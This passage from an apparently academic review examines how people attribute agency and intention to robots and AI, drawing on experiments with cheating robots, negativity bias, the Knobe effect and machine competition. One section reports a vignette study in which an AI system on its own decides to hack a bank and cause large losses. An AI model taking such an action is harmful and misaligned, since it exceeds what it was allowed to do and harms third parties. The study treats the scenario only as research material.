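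The insulting robot should in theory help to separate unpleasantness from losing, because it was rude to the participant but conceded the round. At the second event, its effects on both words and emotion fell between those of cheating and stretching, but many participants laughed at the insult, so it may not have been a bad outcome for them. Participants also rated the insulting robot as more knowledgeable than the control robot, even though it had just lost. Yasuda and colleagues suggest that the robot implied it was the better player by calling the participant a bad one. If so, a robot can seem more knowledgeable by claiming to be better, without showing that it is. The difference in ratings was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers compared many traits.

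### Breaking a norm

The remaining explanation is that people see agency in all norm violations, including cheating. Yasuda and colleagues take this reasoning from Korman and colleagues (2019). When a man puts his rubbish in a bin, we can explain it by the rule that rubbish goes in bins. If he drops it on the street, the rule can't explain it, so we look for a reason in his mind, such as laziness.

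The weak results for cursing and insulting give this explanation little support, although they don't rule it out. Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (2022), Frazier, McCurry and colleagues showed people a video of a humanoid robot on wheels. The robot either joined a queue or entered a lift politely, or it cut into the queue or crowded the other passenger. On scales from 1 to 7, the 64 people who saw the polite robot gave it an average of 6.14 for acting intentionally and 5.83 for being aware of what it was doing. The 58 who saw the rude robot gave it 5.41 and 4.88. Ratings of whether the robot *wanted* to do what it did were closer, at 5.41 and 5.03, and did not differ reliably. Frazier and colleagues report that Korman and colleagues had found the same overall pattern.

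Frazier and colleagues also cite Yasuda's experiment as showing that norm violations don't raise perceived agency, but they omit cheating, the one violation that raised it.

A robot that cuts into a queue may not have noticed it. A robot that waits its turn shows that it has noticed the queue and knows what to do, so viewers may take politeness as a sign of competence. They trusted the polite robot's performance more (5.71 against 4.61). At rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the robot has to notice the human's hand to cheat successfully. Breaking a rule may therefore suggest agency only when it's hard to explain as a mistake.

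The way researchers measure agency matters too. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied a norm violation that seems to benefit the observer. They asked people to imagine that a robot or a man offered them a parking space, in some cases with an unexplained $10 for taking it, and analyzed responses from 664 participants. When a robot added the money, people were more likely to explain the offer by what the robot wanted or believed, and less likely to explain it by its programming. Yet across all the robots and the man, the average intentionality rating was lower with the money (4.14 on a seven-point scale) than without it (4.44). That rating combined "intentional" with "rational", "self-reliant" and "intelligent", so people could have given a lower rating because the offer seemed foolish, even if they thought it had a purpose.

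The experiments on norms may differ partly because Yasuda and colleagues looked for mental states in people's own descriptions, while Frazier and colleagues asked for ratings. Someone explaining a robot's odd behaviour may suggest a motive and still think the robot seems less aware than a well-behaved one.

The $10 offer also shows that people can look for a motive when they seem to be gaining. Participants agreed more that the robot or man had hidden reasons, or that something was wrong with the space, when the money was on offer (an average of 4.55) than when it wasn't (3.10). But since they suspected a catch, a supporter of the harm account could say that they were responding to a loss they expected.

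### Separating the motive from the loss

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In every row of the table for Litoiu's experiment, the robot's score and the human's change by equal and opposite amounts. This design could not show, with any number of participants, whether people responded to the robot's apparent wish to win or to their own loss. Ullman's study comes closer to separating the two because its participants only watched, but they could still sympathise with the person who was cheated.

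A crossed design would need a failed cheat and an unintended win. For the failed cheat, the robot could start changing its scissors to paper against the participant's rock but finish too late, so the participant keeps the win. For the accidental win, the robot could show paper against scissors, say it needs to stretch its hand, and then close the hand into a fist, which counts as rock and wins. The intention account predicts that participants will see more agency in the failed cheat, while the performance and harm accounts predict more in the accidental win. The experimenter would have to check that participants believed the win was an accident. When Frazier and colleagues pretested their videos, viewers didn't recognise the robot's mistakes as unintentional, and a robot that stretches its hand just as it is about to lose would look suspicious.

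The experimenter could also separate performance from harm by putting the robot and the participant on the same team against a third player, so that the robot's cheating would win the round for both of them. If participants attributed as much agency to a robot that cheated for their side as to one that cheated against them, their own losses couldn't explain why they saw agency in it.

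## Harmful outcomes and the inference that someone meant them

When a person loses to a machine, the performance account and the harm account both predict that she will see more agency in it. This overlap made the experiments with cheating robots hard to interpret. To separate the two accounts, researchers need bad outcomes in which nobody else wins.

### Losses without a winner

Carey Morewedge produced losses of this kind in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*. He began with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In Experiment 1A, described at the beginning, participants were more likely to think their partner was a human rather than a computer when the offer was unusually stingy than when it was unusually generous. Both kinds of offer were unusual,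 so rarity alone can't explain the difference. Greed might explain it, because a person has a use for the money and a computer doesn't.

In Experiment 1B, the human partners had no financial stake in the game, so greed no longer gave them a reason to be stingy. Even so, participants more often thought the stingy partners were human. They may have carried over a habit from ordinary bargaining, where people who make stingy offers usually profit from them. But a partner who can't keep the money doesn't end up with more by offering less, so relative performance doesn't explain the result.

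Experiments 2 and 3 used gambles instead of a partner. Participants knew that they were as likely to win as to lose, and that another participant, who was impartial, might have influenced the result. They were most likely to infer interference after a loss. According to Carnegie Mellon University, this was true whether they had expected to win or lose, which is evidence against surprise as the explanation. The other participant wasn't competing with them and so couldn't outperform them. They also didn't need to see this person appear to pursue a goal. The bias therefore seems to come from the loss itself, which neither the performance account nor the intention account predicts.

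These experiments measured whether people thought an agent was behind an event, which is slightly different from whether they thought a particular thing was an agent. A football fan who suspects the referee of fixing a match already believed that referees have aims. The two judgements are closer for a machine, since someone who decides that her computer deleted a file out of spite is also crediting it with a motive.

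Morewedge thinks that people find somebody's intentions a more satisfying explanation than pure chance, but that they keep the credit for good outcomes. His example is the Boston Red Sox, whose supporters blamed a curse for 86 years without a championship. When the team won in 2004 and 2007, nobody thanked the ghost of its former star Ted Williams. Supporters credited the players, so they still saw agency behind the victories but attributed it to their own team. The bias may therefore affect whom people see as responsible more than how much agency they see overall.

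### A claw that shuts a box

If people blamed others only to protect their pride, young infants shouldn't show the bias. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, Hamlin and Baron (2014) tested 40 six-month-old infants, 20 in each of two conditions. The infants watched a toy horse struggle to lift the lid of a clear box with a toy inside. On the horse's fifth try, a mechanical claw either helped it lift the lid and reach the toy or pushed the lid down and kept it from the toy. Each infant saw one of these events twice.

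The infants then watched the same claw grasp one of two other toys until they lost interest. Hamlin and Baron swapped the toys' positions. In some later trials, the claw moved along its old path and grasped the new toy, and in others it took a new path to the old toy. An infant who thinks the claw is after a particular toy should look longer when it grasps the new toy. In earlier studies, infants had done this for a human hand but not for a claw.

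A second experiment, with 40 more infants, replaced the horse with a third claw. The box opened and closed as before, but this no longer helped or harmed a character that seemed to want the toy.

| What the claw had done | Looking at new toy (seconds) | Looking at new path (seconds) | Infants who looked longer at new toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the box on the horse | 4.95 | 3.99 | 16 of 20 |
| Opened the box with the horse | 3.91 | 4.33 | 9 of 20 |
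| Shut the box on a third claw | 3.14 | 3.39 | 11 of 20 |
| Opened the box with a third claw | 3.93 | 3.78 | 9 of 20 |

Only the infants who had seen the claw thwart the horse treated the claw as having a goal. The claw succeeded whether it helped or thwarted the horse, so success can't explain the difference. The infants themselves lost nothing, which suggests that harm to somebody else can be enough for them to infer a goal. Hamlin and Baron also doubt that infants learn the bias from experience. The adults around a baby spend most of their time making things better for it, so a baby who learned from them should expect agents to bring good outcomes.

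The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Hamlin and Baron first tested 16 infants in each condition, then added four more to each after seeing a significant effect in one condition and a marginal difference between the two. Looking at the results before deciding whether to continue makes a false positive more likely. The comparison between the claw that thwarted the horse and the claw that thwarted another claw fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Without a reliable difference between them, infants might have been responding to the lid slamming shut and not to the horse being thwarted.

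Another explanation favours the intention account. Infants may have seen a separate goal in the unhelpful claw because it opposed the horse, whether or not it did any harm. The helpful claw lifted the lid together with the horse, so an infant could attribute the whole movement to the horse. The unhelpful claw pushed the other way, which nothing the horse wanted could explain. A claw that pulled the horse back from the edge of a table would oppose the horse but help it. If infants treated that claw as an agent too, harm would not be what led them to see an agent.

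### When blaming somebody is reasonable

Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, argued that it can be rational to blame a hidden agent for a bad outcome. If such agents are known to cause bad outcomes, a bad outcome is evidence that one of them intervened. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, used a version of the 2019 study's task with 90 people aged 7 to 25.

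In a game set in the Wild West, participants looked for gold by choosing between two mines. The better mine gave gold 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent. Each of three territories had an agent who intervened on 30 per cent of turns. The robber replaced the gold in both mines with rocks, the millionaire put gold in both, and the sheriff distributed rocks and gold at random. Participants knew whose territory they were in but did not know when the agent intervened. After each turn, they said whether they thought the agent had done so.

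Bayes' rule gives the answer of an ideal observer who knows all these rates:

P(agent intervened | outcome) = P(outcome | agent intervened) × P(agent intervened) ÷ P(outcome)

Suppose a participant digs at the better mine in the robber's territory and finds rocks. The robber always leaves rocks, and without him the mine gives rocks 20 per cent of the time. The probability that he was there is therefore 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68 per cent. The next table gives the same calculation for the other cases, assuming the sheriff leaves rocks half the time.

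| Territory | Agent's probability after rocks | Agent's probability after gold |
|---|---|---|
| Robber | 68% | 0% |
| Millionaire | 0% | 35% |
| Sheriff | 52% | 21% |

Someone at the better mine should suspect the sheriff more than twice as often after finding rocks as after finding gold, even though he has no preference for rocks, because that mine seldom produces rocks on its own. Similarly, people whose affairs usually go well have some reason to suspect interference when things go badly, even if the agents around them are impartial. Cohen and colleagues found that participants did blame the hidden agents more after rocks than after gold. An ideal observer who kept to the better mine would have done the same, so this result does not prove that they were biased.

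In Dorfman's model, the inference also affects what people learn about the mine. A simple learner moves her estimate of its value part of the way towards each new result. The Bayesian learner moves it less if she thinks that an agent caused the result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (1 − P(agent intervened | outcome)) × (result − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, and a result counts as 1 for gold and 0 for rocks. With an old estimate of 0.6 and α at 0.5, a simple learner who finds rocks lowers the estimate to 0.3. One who is 68 per cent sure that the robber did it lowers the estimate only to about 0.5. Dorfman and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants. As predicted, people learned less from bad outcomes when a hidden agent caused bad outcomes, and less from good outcomes when the agent caused good ones.

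In the study by Cohen and colleagues, children aged 7 to 12 mostly understood which agent caused what, blaming the robber for rocks and crediting the millionaire with gold. But the model that best fitted their choices ignored the agents, whereas the Bayesian models best fitted the choices of adolescents and adults. A person can therefore say that an agent caused something and still not take that into account when deciding what to do next.

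The Bayesian reply doesn't fully answer Morewedge. In his gambles, wins and losses were equally likely, and the person who might interfere was impartial. If that person interferes 30 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule puts the probability of interference at 30 per cent after either a win or a loss. His participants departed from this, unless they believed that people who interfere tend to do harm. If they thought that 80 per cent of interference leads to a loss, they should put the probability at 41 per cent after a loss and 15 per cent after a win. Such a belief might be sensible outside the laboratory, or it might itself be the negativity bias. An experimenter could test for this belief by asking participants, before the first gamble, what they expected someone who interfered to do.

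Suspicion may also be worthwhile when it is probably wrong. In Hamlin and Baron's example, mistaking a garden hose for a snake is much less serious than mistaking a snake for a hose. If missing a real snake is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to jump back whenever the probability of a snake is above one in eleven. That justifies jumping back, but not believing that the hose is a snake. If people in a study can only choose between "somebody did it" and "it was chance", researchers could mistake caution for belief.

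### The chairman and the environment

People can agree that the chairman of a company is an agent and still disagree about what he meant to do. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told participants about a vice-president who proposes a new programme that will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. Of the participants who heard this story, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Knobe told other participants the same story with "harm" changed to "help", and only 23 per cent of them said the chairman had helped the environment intentionally.

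The chairman's attitude, foreknowledge and commercial success are the same in both stories. People's view of what he intended seems to change only because the side effect is bad in one and good in the other. This is called the Knobe effect, or side-effect effect.

One leading explanation is that people first blame the chairman for the harm, and this leads them to say he caused it intentionally. In the other story, he deserves no praise because he didn't care about helping, so people have no reason to call the help intentional.

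The main rival explanation is that the two stories provide different evidence about the chairman's mind, even though he says the same thing in both. He has to override a reason to stop when he goes ahead despite a known harm, but going ahead with a known benefit reveals little because he has nothing to override. On this view, people judge him in much the same way as they look for a motive behind litter on the street but not behind litter in a bin. The two explanations make different predictions when breaking a rule does good. Suppose an official ignores a cruel order so that he can get home early, and prisoners survive as a result. He has knowingly overridden the order, but most people wouldn't blame him. The rival explanation predicts that they will still say he disobeyed intentionally.

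Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, tested the role of blame in a different kind of case, where somebody gets what he wants by luck. Sam wants to upset his neighbour by shooting a vase the neighbour inherited. Fred wants to shoot a vase to win a game. Both are poor shots and miss wildly, but in each story the bullet bounces off a rock and breaks the vase. In longer versions, the bullet hits a car's tyre and sets off a chain of accidents involving a falling branch, a mousetrap and a frightened squirrel. Each of the 306 participants read one of ten stories. They considered Sam's act more intentional than Fred's in all but the most extreme version.

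Sousa and colleagues think people have two ideas of intentional action. On the simpler one, a person does something intentionally if he intended the result and got it. On the stricter one, he also has to get it in the way he planned. Blame draws attention to what Sam wanted, which favours the simpler idea. When people consider whether Fred deserves credit, many also care whether he won by skill, and a lucky ricochet doesn't count as skill.

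So competence affects judgements of intention. Sam and Fred shoot equally badly, but the bad shooting makes people less inclined to call the act intentional in Fred's case than in Sam's. If people judge machines in the same way, a robot that does something useful by a fluke will seem to have meant it less than one that does it skilfully, but a fluke may not make damage seem less intended. An experiment that used only helpful tasks would then find that skill affects judged intention, while one that used only harmful tasks might find hardly any effect.

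People don't always assume that harm was intended, however. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) found evidence that both adults and preschool children have a "good intention prior". When an action has good and bad effects, they presume that the actor intends only the good ones, until they learn otherwise. People may drop this presumption for the chairman because he announces that he doesn't care. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* describes a bias in the other direction. In its first experiment, 323 people read about characters with several motives and expected the characters to act on the worst one. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns which effects someone intended and the second concerns what someone will do next. But together they make it hard to defend a simple version of the harm account, in which bad outcomes always lead people to see bad intentions.

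### A shove and a fall

Because the stories about the chairman vary only the side effect, they can't show how much the outcome matters compared with direct evidence of intention. *Outcome-Based Evaluations of Social Interaction Valence in a Contingent Response Context* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2019) varied both. Its short animations show one cartoon figure, a hexagon or a square with a face, bumping into another. The first figure either faces the second as it approaches or looks the other way while dodging a ball. The second either moves slightly or falls over. In half of the experiments, the first figure hits a block, which then hits the second.

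Four groups of 44 adults each watched all four combinations. They rated how far the first figure had intentionally affected the second, from 1 to 7, and how hostile or friendly the interaction was, from −5 to 5. Because the design is crossed, the effects of the two factors can be calculated with the formulas introduced at the beginning. The results below come from the two groups for which Yin and colleagues reversed the roles of the hexagon and the square.

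| Rating | Effect of facing the other figure | Effect of the other figure falling over |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, direct hit | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Intention, hit through a block | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Friendliness, direct hit | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Friendliness, hit through a block | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Judgements of intention depended on the direction of the face and hardly changed with the severity of the fall, whereas the reverse was true of judgements of friendliness. The other two groups showed the same pattern for intention. A fall could also count as a success for a figure that wanted to knock the other one over, so the result does not favour the performance account over the harm account.

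Outcomes may still affect perceived intention in some cases. Morewedge and Knobe compared bad outcomes with good ones, whereas Yin and colleagues compared only a small harm with a larger one. Their participants also saw all four versions and could replay each film while they answered, which would have made the direction of the face hard to miss. Yin and colleagues asked two of the groups how capable each figure was of planning, but they asked before the films began, so the answers can't show whether a figure seemed more of an agent after shoving another.

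### An AI that robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, published in March 2026, keeps the harm the same and varies who made the decisions behind it. Participants read that a powerful AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank and caused millions of dollars in losses, after talking with a user who wanted money for a political campaign. In one version, the user told the AI to get the money by hacking the bank. In another, he only asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose hacking. In the third, he only mentioned his plans, and the AI decided by itself to seek money and to hack the bank for it. About 160 people each read one version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

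| Who made the decisions | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI hacks the bank competently and causes the same losses in every version, so neither its performance nor the harm can explain the change between the first row and the second. Whether the AI chose the means made a large difference, but the researchers detected no further difference when it also chose the goal. This doesn't fit the expectation that people care most about whether a machine has aims of its own.

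The researchers explain the pattern by distinguishing between intending an action and intending its outcome. Somebody intends an action if they do it knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint. They intend an outcome if they want or foresee it. A person can have either intention without the other. The user who asks for quick money wants a result but hasn't chosen the crime that produces it. The AI chooses the crime but needn't want the bank's customers to be poorer, just as the chairman chose the programme without wanting to damage anything. Participants saw whoever had freely chosen the action as the main cause.

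When participants in an earlier version of the experiment explained their answers, 26 per cent of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent a broken norm. Only 6 per cent mentioned the AI's capabilities. This counts slightly against the performance account, but participants had already read in the vignette that the AI was powerful, so they had little reason to mention it.

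Another experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack the bank and the human obeyed, the human was rated 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed the same order. People seem to think an order constrains an AI but does little to excuse a person, who could have refused.

Ratings of cause are still a poor substitute for ratings of agency. In another experiment, the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the planner (78 against 69). If causal ratings reflected who had aims, we would expect the planner to be rated higher.

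### How an outcome can change the apparent intention

Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg model judgements of responsibility as a combination of the intention an observer infers from someone's behaviour and the difference that behaviour made to the outcome. On this model, the outcome would affect judgements of responsibility but not the inferred intention. But Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes a "backwards inference" in which people also use the outcome to infer what the person had in mind.

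Backwards inference isn't necessarily a mistake. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule says:

odds that it was meant, after the outcome = odds before × P(outcome | meant) ÷ P(outcome | not meant)

Suppose a boy is twice as likely to break a window if he aims at it as if he doesn't. An observer who was 50 per cent sure he was aiming at it should become 67 per cent sure when it breaks. An observer who saw him take aim, and was already 95 per cent sure, should become only 97 per cent sure. Outcomes should therefore matter most when people have little other evidence of intention, as in Morewedge's gambles, and least when they can see what somebody is trying to do. This may partly explain why the fall made so little difference to Yin's participants, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their average ratings of intention were well short of either end of the scale. They may also have realised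 that a person can knock someone over just as easily by accident.

The performance and intention accounts are therefore not independent. Some observers might rate a robot's agency only by how sure they are that it meant to do what it did. If they were 50 per cent sure before they saw the result and 67 per cent sure after the robot won, their ratings would rise by 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An experimenter would record this as an effect of success, though the observers treated the win only as evidence of a goal.

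To detect this, the experimenter could stop the film just before the result, as Kryven did with the mouse, and ask half of the participants what the robot was trying to do. The other half would answer after seeing the result. Any difference between their answers would show how far the outcome had changed the apparent intention. To measure the effect of harm as well, the experimenter could give every participant a small bet on the robot's game and flip a coin to decide whether it was for or against the robot. All of them would watch the same robot win with the same skill, but half would lose money. The performance account predicts that the winners and losers of the bet will see equal agency in the robot, while the harm account predicts that the losers will see more.

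## Machines that outperform people

To vary whether a machine outperforms people, experimenters have to make people compete with it and control how skilled it is. A bet on a robot can change which spectators gain or lose from its success, but not whether it is better than them at the task. Most experimenters who have arranged such contests asked how able the machine seemed or how its opponents felt about themselves afterwards, and few asked whether it seemed to have aims.

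### A race against a robot arm

In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had 60 people race a robot arm at a dull task. Each player got a string of 20 characters, counted the Gs and put a block in a bin marked 3, 4 or 5. A correct answer earned a point and a new string. Each person played ten two-minute rounds.

The experimenters kept the robot's speed steady within each round but changed it at random between rounds, so its final score ranged from about 5 to about 45 points. The participants averaged 20, so the same person beat the robot easily in some rounds and lost badly in others.

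The players' scores set the odds in a lottery for a small cash prize:

chance of winning the prize (%) = 50 + participant's score − robot's score

Someone with 20 points had a 65 per cent chance of winning against a robot with 5 and a 25 per cent chance against a robot with 45. After each round, participants rated the robot's competence, how much they liked it, and their confidence in their ability to do the task. The table gives the estimated change in each measure as the robot's score rises from 5 to 45.

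| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Robot's competence (1–5) | +1.6 |
| Liking for the robot (1–5) | −0.6 |
| Participant's confidence in own ability (1–7) | −0.9 |
| Participant's own score (points) | −1.7 |

People thought the faster robot more competent and liked it less. Neither rating shows whether they saw it as an agent.

The experiment would have tested the performance account well if it had also asked, after each round, whether the robot was trying to win. At every speed, the arm picked up its block and carried it to a bin, and it could recover from a failed grasp, so the evidence that it was pursuing a goal was much the same in fast and slow rounds. The screen also showed a projected final score for each player, so the result was unlikely to surprise anyone. Answers to the extra question would have shown whether perceived agency rose with the robot's score.

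Kshirsagar and colleagues found very little anthropomorphism in participants' written comments. One person called the arm a prop and the real opponent a counter going up at a steady rate. Another said it was obvious when the robot was "going easy" on them. This participant saw a purpose in the robot's slow rounds, though the speeds were random, which is the reverse of what the performance account predicts. It's only one comment, but it shows how a poor result can look deliberate to someone who has already seen the machine do better.

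The experiment also doesn't show whether people responded to the robot's score itself or to how it compared with their own. Participants scored from 0 to 35 in a round, so a robot with 20 points beat some and lost to others. Kshirsagar and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could compare how these two groups rated the same robot. The comparison would be imperfect because participants' scores depended partly on how hard they chose to try.

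### What losing does to the loser

Participants did try slightly less hard against a fast robot. Kshirsagar and colleagues had expected this from a theory of loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. On this theory, people compare what they get with what they might have got:

value of competing = pv + p(1 − p)v − λp(1 − p)v − cost of effort

Here p is the chance of winning, v is the value of the prize, and λ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain. The first term is the expected prize, the second is the pleasure of having won when one might have lost, and the third is the disappointment of having lost when one might have won. If losses count double (λ = 2), the first three terms simplify to p²v. Raising the chance of winning from 65 to 66 per cent is then worth 0.0131v, while raising it from 25 to 26 per cent is worth 0.0051v. An extra percentage point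 against the slow robot is worth about two and a half times as much as one against the fast robot, so it makes sense to work harder against the slow robot.

The robot's mind doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. A person would do just as well to ease off against a number on a screen, so reduced effort against a strong machine can't serve as a measure of agency attribution. A comparison with human opponents points the same way. Kshirsagar and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Gill and Prowse, in which people competed with people, and estimated that each extra point by the opponent cost a player 0.045 points. The figure for the robot was 0.043. The tasks were different, and the human figure is too uncertain to rule out no effect at all, but there is no sign that people needed to face another mind to be discouraged. (Loss aversion explains the results only in part. It also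 predicts more effort for larger prizes, and Kshirsagar and colleagues couldn't detect any.)

Participants thought less of their own ability after a round against a fast robot, even though the task never changed and the robot didn't interfere with their work. This remained true after the researchers controlled for participants' own scores. People evidently do measure themselves against a machine, as the performance account requires, but the only demonstrated effect of the comparison was on their opinion of themselves.

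OwnYourAI's *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, a company's summary of academic research, describes a second experiment, in which people played a visual reasoning game against what they were told was an AI. Being outperformed lowered the players' own feeling of control and their confidence in their ability at the task, and both changes contributed to anxiety about AI. This experiment has the same limitation as the first, because neither measure concerns whether the AI seemed to have aims.

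### The same robot, different results

A direct test of the performance account would keep the machine's behaviour the same and vary only the human's results. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed two experiments that come close to this, though the robot was a partner rather than an opponent.

In the first experiment, participants searched 24 simulated buildings over three missions. A robot entered each building first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear always neutralised a threat, and entering a dangerous building without it always killed the participant's character. Some participants worked with a robot that was always right, and others with one that had a faulty camera, missed threats such as gunmen and was right 80 per cent of the time. The robot's recommendations were scripted, so two people with the same version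 could get different results only by choosing differently when to follow its advice.

Participants who chose well rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity. After adjusting for the version of the robot and how often people followed its advice, Gurney and colleagues estimated that someone who made the right choice in all 24 buildings would rate the robot about 0.75 points higher for benevolence, on a scale from 1 to 7, than someone who made the right choice in 18. For integrity, the difference would be about 0.5 points. Both estimates are rough. With 199 participants, the true difference in benevolence could be anything from about 0.1 to 1.4 points. Only 78 people answered all the questions about the robot's ability, too few to show whether those ratings also depended on the participant's choices.

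This is the opposite of what we would expect if people thought more highly of a machine the more it outperformed them. Those who overruled the faulty robot at the right moments did better than they would have by following its advice, and this seems to have made them think more highly of it.

Benevolence is different from agency. A participant whose character keeps dying may decide that the robot is out to get her, which would lower its benevolence rating and raise her estimate of its agency. But to agree with several of the benevolence statements, such as that the robot understands her goals and is concerned about her welfare, a participant has to credit it with a mind. People seem to have agreed with these statements more readily when things had gone well for them.

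Gurney and colleagues regard this as a bias, since the participants' own choices had caused the differences in outcome. But participants who followed the fallible robot at the right times had to tell its good advice from its bad advice, so they may have understood better how it worked. They would then have had better grounds for agreeing that "sound principles" guided it. An experimenter could rule out this explanation by deciding at random who did well.

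### AlphaZero and the chicken

AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, plays chess, Go and shogi better than any human. If people see agency in whatever outperforms them, they should rate AlphaZero very high in agency. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 American adults about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and a corporation. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of them, and rated each from 0 to 100 on how far it could make plans and work towards goals, and on how far it could exercise self-control. The average of the two ratings was its agency score.

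Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest among the AI systems at 39, with AlphaZero also near the top. Jennie, a robot puppy, scored lowest of them at 22. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. AlphaZero's score did not differ reliably from a chicken's, and people rated every AI system below an ant.

These raters knew that AlphaZero was better than they were, because they had read in its description that it beats the best human players. Knowing that a machine is superhuman at something is therefore not enough to make people see much agency in it. The ranking of the animals supports the same conclusion, since ants can't play chess.

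But under the performance account, skill doesn't have to be the only thing that matters, and AlphaZero differs from an ant in many other ways, such as not being alive. AlphaZero scored low, but nobody rated a version of it that plays badly, which might have scored even lower.

Comparisons between the AI systems are somewhat more informative, and they give the account mixed support. AlphaZero and Cicero scored higher than the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, as the account predicts. However, they also scored higher than DALL-E, an image generator that can probably draw better than most of the people who rated it. Two other systems outscored the same low-scoring group by a similar margin, although their descriptions gave raters no reason to think the systems outperformed them. They were Sophia, a humanoid robot capable of "simple verbal conversations", and a Tesla that drives itself under human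 supervision.

The intention account fits the ratings a little better. Participants saw more agency in AgentGPT, described as achieving complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks, than in ChatGPT, described as conversing and answering questions. Yet they gave a low score to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner described as finding its way around furniture and cleaning without human help. Perhaps cleaning a floor is too simple a goal to suggest much planning.

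The descriptions may also explain AlphaZero's high rank among the machines. Participants read that it could "develop and employ advanced gaming strategies" and then answered a question on the same page about whether it could make plans. Ladak and colleagues suggest that games of strategy seem to demand long-term planning. If so, people may have been responding to the kind of task AlphaZero does, and might have rated a mediocre chess program almost as highly.

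The raters in the survey had not lost to AlphaZero themselves, and contact with a system can change how people rate it. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its responses to three short prompts. Research on the genius effect also suggests that losing in person matters, since people who had lost to a rival rated that rival's ability higher than onlookers did. The survey is therefore evidence against the version of the performance account in which a reputation for superiority is enough, but it does not test the version in which people have to experience defeat themselves.

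The survey also shows that people can rate a machine high for agency but low for responsibility, compared with other AIs. Ladak and colleagues measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the thing to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. AlphaZero was near the top of the AIs for agency but second from bottom for moral agency. The Tesla had the highest moral agency score of the AIs, 55, which was about the same as a chimpanzee's. The researchers think people may have been considering how much damage each system could do, and a system that plays Go could do little.

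### From good translations to planning machines

The August 2026 translation study *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* found that perceived quality predicted perceived intelligence (standardised coefficient 0.77), which in turn predicted agency attribution (0.65). These results appear to support the performance account directly, but the details of the study show that they can't establish that better performance makes people see more agency.

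The 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, believed that a tool called TransLingo was translating a text into Chinese and back into English. In fact, the researchers had used ChatGPT beforehand to paraphrase each text so that it was easy to read. For some participants, a researcher had then restored content that the paraphrase had lost. The texts were either simple stories or passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. The last column of the table averages answers to four questions about the tool, including how well it could anticipate what was about to be written and how well it could plan.

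| Text and version | Quality (1–7) | Intelligence (1–7) | Agency-related capacities (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story, easy version | 5.27 | 5.81 | 5.77 |
| Simple story, faithful version | 5.85 | 6.21 | 6.82 |
| Marcus Aurelius, easy version | 5.21 | 5.64 | 6.22 |
| Marcus Aurelius, faithful version | 5.23 | 5.54 | 5.72 |

With the simple stories, people who saw the faithful version rated the tool higher on everything. With Marcus Aurelius, the two versions got about the same ratings, and the half-point drop in the last column could easily be chance. Yet automatic comparisons with the originals showed that the faithful version kept more of the content in both cases. If the tool's performance affected how much agency people saw in it, it did so only when readers could recognise a better translation. Weak planners seem to have had the same trouble judging the mouse in the maze.

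The researchers collected data on the easy and faithful versions in different periods, so they did not assign people to versions at random. Data collection ran from August 2023 to February 2025, when many people were getting used to chatbots, and a general change in attitudes to AI could have produced a difference between the versions. But such a change should have affected readers of both kinds of text, and the difference appeared only for the simple stories. The comparison of versions is therefore better evidence for the performance account than the two coefficients are, although it rests on only two stories and two passages.

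The coefficients come from a model in which perceived quality leads to perceived intelligence, which leads to agency attribution. The researchers chose that order on theoretical grounds, and the data can't confirm it. In a simple chain of this kind, the correlation between the first and last ratings should equal the product of the two steps:

0.77 × 0.65 ≈ 0.50

The order could also be reversed. People who are inclined to see a planner in the tool may therefore think it intelligent, and then judge its translations more kindly. This explanation predicts exactly the same correlations, as does a third in which an impression of intelligence comes first and raises the other two ratings separately. Adding participants would not distinguish these three explanations, because they all fit the three correlations equally well.

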